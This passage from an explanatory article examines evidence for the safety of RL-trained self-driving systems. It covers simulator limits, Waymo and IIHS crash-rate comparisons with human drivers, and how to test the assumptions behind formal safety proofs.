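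The amount of driving also matters. Wang and Althoff's safety layer caused no collisions in at most 26 hours of simulated motorway driving, which is too little to rule out a rate of one every nine hours. SECRM-2D's crash-free SUMO tests put no upper limit on its collision rate, because the number of drives is unknown.

The formula also applies only if the test drives are a random sample of the traffic the car will meet. Chen and colleagues started all 1,500 training runs from the same positions, so the absence of crashes is weak evidence of safety from other starting positions.

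### What a simulator leaves out

A dangerous event that occurs once in 10,000 drives has an 82% chance of never appearing in 2,000 scenarios. Engineers can add such events by hand, but only the ones they think of. The test then no longer measures how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

The other road users are often unrealistic as well. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, considers replayed recordings insufficient. It uses simulated traffic that reacts to the car, although these simulated drivers are only as realistic as the model that controls them.

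According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the self-driving company Waabi scores its simulator at 99.7% for how closely a car's driving there matches its driving on the road. Waabi devised the test itself, and other companies do not share similar measurements. A high average could also hide large errors in emergencies, which make up very little of the driving. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it.

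Simulators also tend to give the policy perfect information, partly because producing realistic camera images takes so much computing. *OPTED* (2026) describes a method that avoids this computing by using RL to train a teacher policy on map data in a simulator without images. A second policy, which drives from sensor images, then learns to imitate the teacher. The trial and error therefore involves no sensing problems, and the second policy has to handle them afterwards.

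### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis now provide evidence from real roads. Waymo's safety data page reports 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. It adjusts the human crash rate to match where in each city its cars drive, leaves out freeways, and corrects the human injury rate for unreported crashes.

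In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers. From the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, they selected the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

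The table shows crashes per million miles. The crash counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The 95% intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Source | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
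| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Police-reportable crash | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–76%) |

The earlier peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than in the human benchmark (95% interval: 87% to 99%).

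When a fleet has driven enough miles, the absence of a certain kind of crash can show that its rate is low. In 271.3 million miles, Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed. The statistical upper limit on its rate is therefore one per 90 million miles, while human drivers would have had about one per 5 million. Deaths are too rare to support a similar conclusion, and Waymo does not yet compare them separately. If human drivers had a certain kind of crash once per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show a lower rate.

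### Problems with the comparison

The results depend on the human benchmark. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses count different outcomes over different periods, but part of the gap may come from Waymo's adjustment for dense districts, where human drivers crash more often.

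Another common error is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The human figure that Cornelisse and colleagues cite, one crash per 800,000 km, is close to the rate for crashes. A single car is in a crash about once every 490,000 km, which is the better standard for a fleet or a simulated car.

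The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two further limits of the IIHS study. At the time, Waymo did not drive on freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Its cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured how empty cars affect the share of crashes with injuries across all American operators. Someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. Among driverless crashes with a person on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

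The fleet data also show the limits of legal safety. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Jang estimates that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, with a 95% interval of 5 to 23. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often in such crashes. Jang notes that driverless cars could exaggerate this difference if they brake abruptly and so get hit from behind more often, although the data show no sign of this.

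### The role of RL in the fleets

Waymo uses RL to train its driving model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model learns in simulation from rewards and penalties, and also from corrected versions of poor driving on real roads. A separate layer in the car then checks each planned trajectory. In its 2026 post, Waymo writes that this layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws, and itself uses AI techniques, including RL.

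This arrangement resembles a learned policy behind a safety layer, but Waymo gives no theorem in either post, nor a period over which safety is guaranteed. It also does not report how often its cars would crash without the layer, or without RL. The cars have cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, and a human can help them on request. The crash rates also combine data from many software versions.

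The low crash rates therefore show that a system trained partly with RL can drive more safely than the average human in these cities, but not that any of the published controllers with a safety proof would do so. According to *OPTED*, nobody has yet demonstrated a practical way to train models that turn sensor data directly into driving plans with RL at the scale needed for superhuman driving.

### Testing the vehicle model

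With a safety proof, engineers need to test how often the proof's assumptions fail rather than how often the car crashes. One assumption is conformance, which means that the proof's model accounts for how the real car moves. Engineers test this by recording a car's commands and motion, then calculating the disturbance the model would need to reproduce each recording. If the car brakes at 7.7 to 8.1 m/s² when the model predicts 8 m/s², the proof has to allow for an error of −0.3 to +0.1 m/s².

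Kochdumper and colleagues did this for their model racing car and obtained disturbances of at most 0.007 m/s² in acceleration and 0.013 radians per second in turning rate. These limits are very narrow and apply to a car driving at no more than 0.5 m/s. For the full-sized car in the 2,000 scenarios, they took the disturbance limits from an earlier study.

Limits fitted to a set of recordings will always cover those recordings, so they need to be tested on new ones. By the same 3/N formula, if 300 new recordings all stay within the limits, up to 1% of future ones may not. The new recordings must also include wet roads and emergency braking.

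Designers often choose the limits by judgement instead. *SCAV'18* (2018), a workshop report on the safe control of autonomous vehicles, describes this as a weakness that can drastically reduce confidence in a verification result. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods when engineers cannot set firm limits on an error, but these do not provide a hard guarantee.

### Testing the sensors

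A limit on sensing error usually concerns accuracy. Wang and Althoff, for example, assume that the car's estimate of its position is accurate to within 0.1 m. Engineers can test this by comparing the estimate with a more accurate reference. But such a limit does not cover a pedestrian the sensors miss, or a wall that appears as open space, as in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway.

Engineers therefore need separate requirements for detection. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues describe a formal language for writing them in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*. One such requirement is that a system that recognises a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 must still recognise the cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in the next five images. A program can check this over many hours of video, but it would miss a cyclist whom the system never recognised, because it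 detects only inconsistency.

Occlusion is a problem even with perfect sensors. Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s reacts in 0.3 s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 16.5 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead, the car hits the pedestrian at about 8.4 m/s. To stop in time, it would have had to pass the van at about 11.7 m/s or less.

Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars. A safety proof for city traffic must therefore include hidden pedestrians from the start. To test that part of the proof, engineers could record how far away each road user was when first visible and compare this with the distance the car needed to stop.

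### How often drivers break the assumed rules

The best measurements concern other drivers. Researchers write a traffic rule as a formula and let a program check it against recorded traffic. Mehdipour and colleagues give the speed limit as an example:

G[0,T] ( v(t) < v_max )

This means the speed v stays below the limit v_max from time 0 to T. The smallest value of v_max − v(t) in that period, the margin, also measures how far a driver stayed under the limit or exceeded it. With a limit of 36 m/s, a top speed of 34 m/s gives a margin of 2 m/s, and a top speed of 38 m/s gives a margin of −2 m/s.

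Drivers often break the rule that matters most to these proofs, the safe following distance:

- **German motorways.** *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time, for a reaction time of 1 s. About one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind, and the share was similar in Chinese recordings.
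- **American roads.** *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analyses 14.3 million data points from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Just over half of the drivers always kept the safe distance. Some of the apparent violations are sensing errors in the recordings.
- **Chinese roads.** In *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022), one driver followed another vehicle at 70 km/h with a gap of 8.1 m, which is about 0.4 s. In a separate 20-minute recording of an intersection, every violation that the program found was a driver running a yellow light.

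These rates are far too high for a designer to treat violations as exceptions, especially in set-based prediction, which relies on drivers keeping this distance.

But some violations don't invalidate a proof. If two cars travel at 30 m/s and can brake equally hard, a follower with a reaction time of 1 s needs a gap of 30 m, while an automated car that reacts in 0.3 s needs only 9 m. A driver who cuts in 20 m ahead breaks the rule for human drivers but leaves the automated car a safe gap. To estimate how often a guarantee would fail, researchers should therefore repeat these measurements with the automated car's own reaction time and braking ability.

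### Testing braking limits and computing time

Engineers can measure the car's own weakest braking on wet and dry roads. Traffic recordings are a poor guide to how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, because they show only how hard drivers did brake.

Uncertainty about braking increases the following distance a car needs. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the follower may brake at only 6 m/s², and the leader may brake at 10 m/s². The follower needs 20.8 m more to stop than the leader does. If tests narrow the range to between 7 and 9 m/s², the difference falls to 9.9 m. Better measurements therefore allow the car to follow more closely without weakening the proof.

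The 3/N formula also applies to computing time. If a safety layer meets its deadline in 100,000 planning cycles in a row, the upper limit on late plans is 3 per 100,000. A car that replans every 0.4 s runs 9,000 cycles an hour, so it could still have one late plan about every four hours. A car with a verified plan in reserve can tolerate this. Kochdumper and colleagues note that their shield's type of optimisation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

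### Rare cases and missing assumptions

Proofs are useful because they cover situations no test is likely to reach, as with the braking rule that failed only above 29.9 m/s. But the real world contains things a proof's model leaves out, which is a reason to test as well. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace miles without a human driver, because those miles reveal situations nobody had anticipated.

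The two kinds of evidence can also support each other. If a proof covers all collisions under its assumptions, a collision can happen only after an assumption has failed, so

collision rate ≤ rate of failed assumptions × chance that a failure leads to a collision

Suppose engineers want to show that a car has at most one collision per 100,000 hours. A direct test would take about 300,000 hours of driving without a collision. With a proof, they could instead drive 3,000 hours without a failed assumption, which would show that assumptions fail at most once per 1,000 hours. They would then stage 300 such failures on a test track. If none led to a collision, the chance of a collision after a failure would be at most 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one collision per 100,000 hours. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

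This saves effort only if failures are rare. If another driver breaks an assumed rule once an hour, the engineers would need to stage about 300,000 failures, which removes the advantage. Drivers often follow too closely, so designers gain more by extending a proof to cover common violations than by measuring the remaining ones more precisely.

The calculation also requires a complete list of assumptions. Engineers who had not thought of reflective walls would not count them as failures or stage them on a track. They would have to discover the problem by driving, then add reflective walls to the sensor model and repeat the proof.
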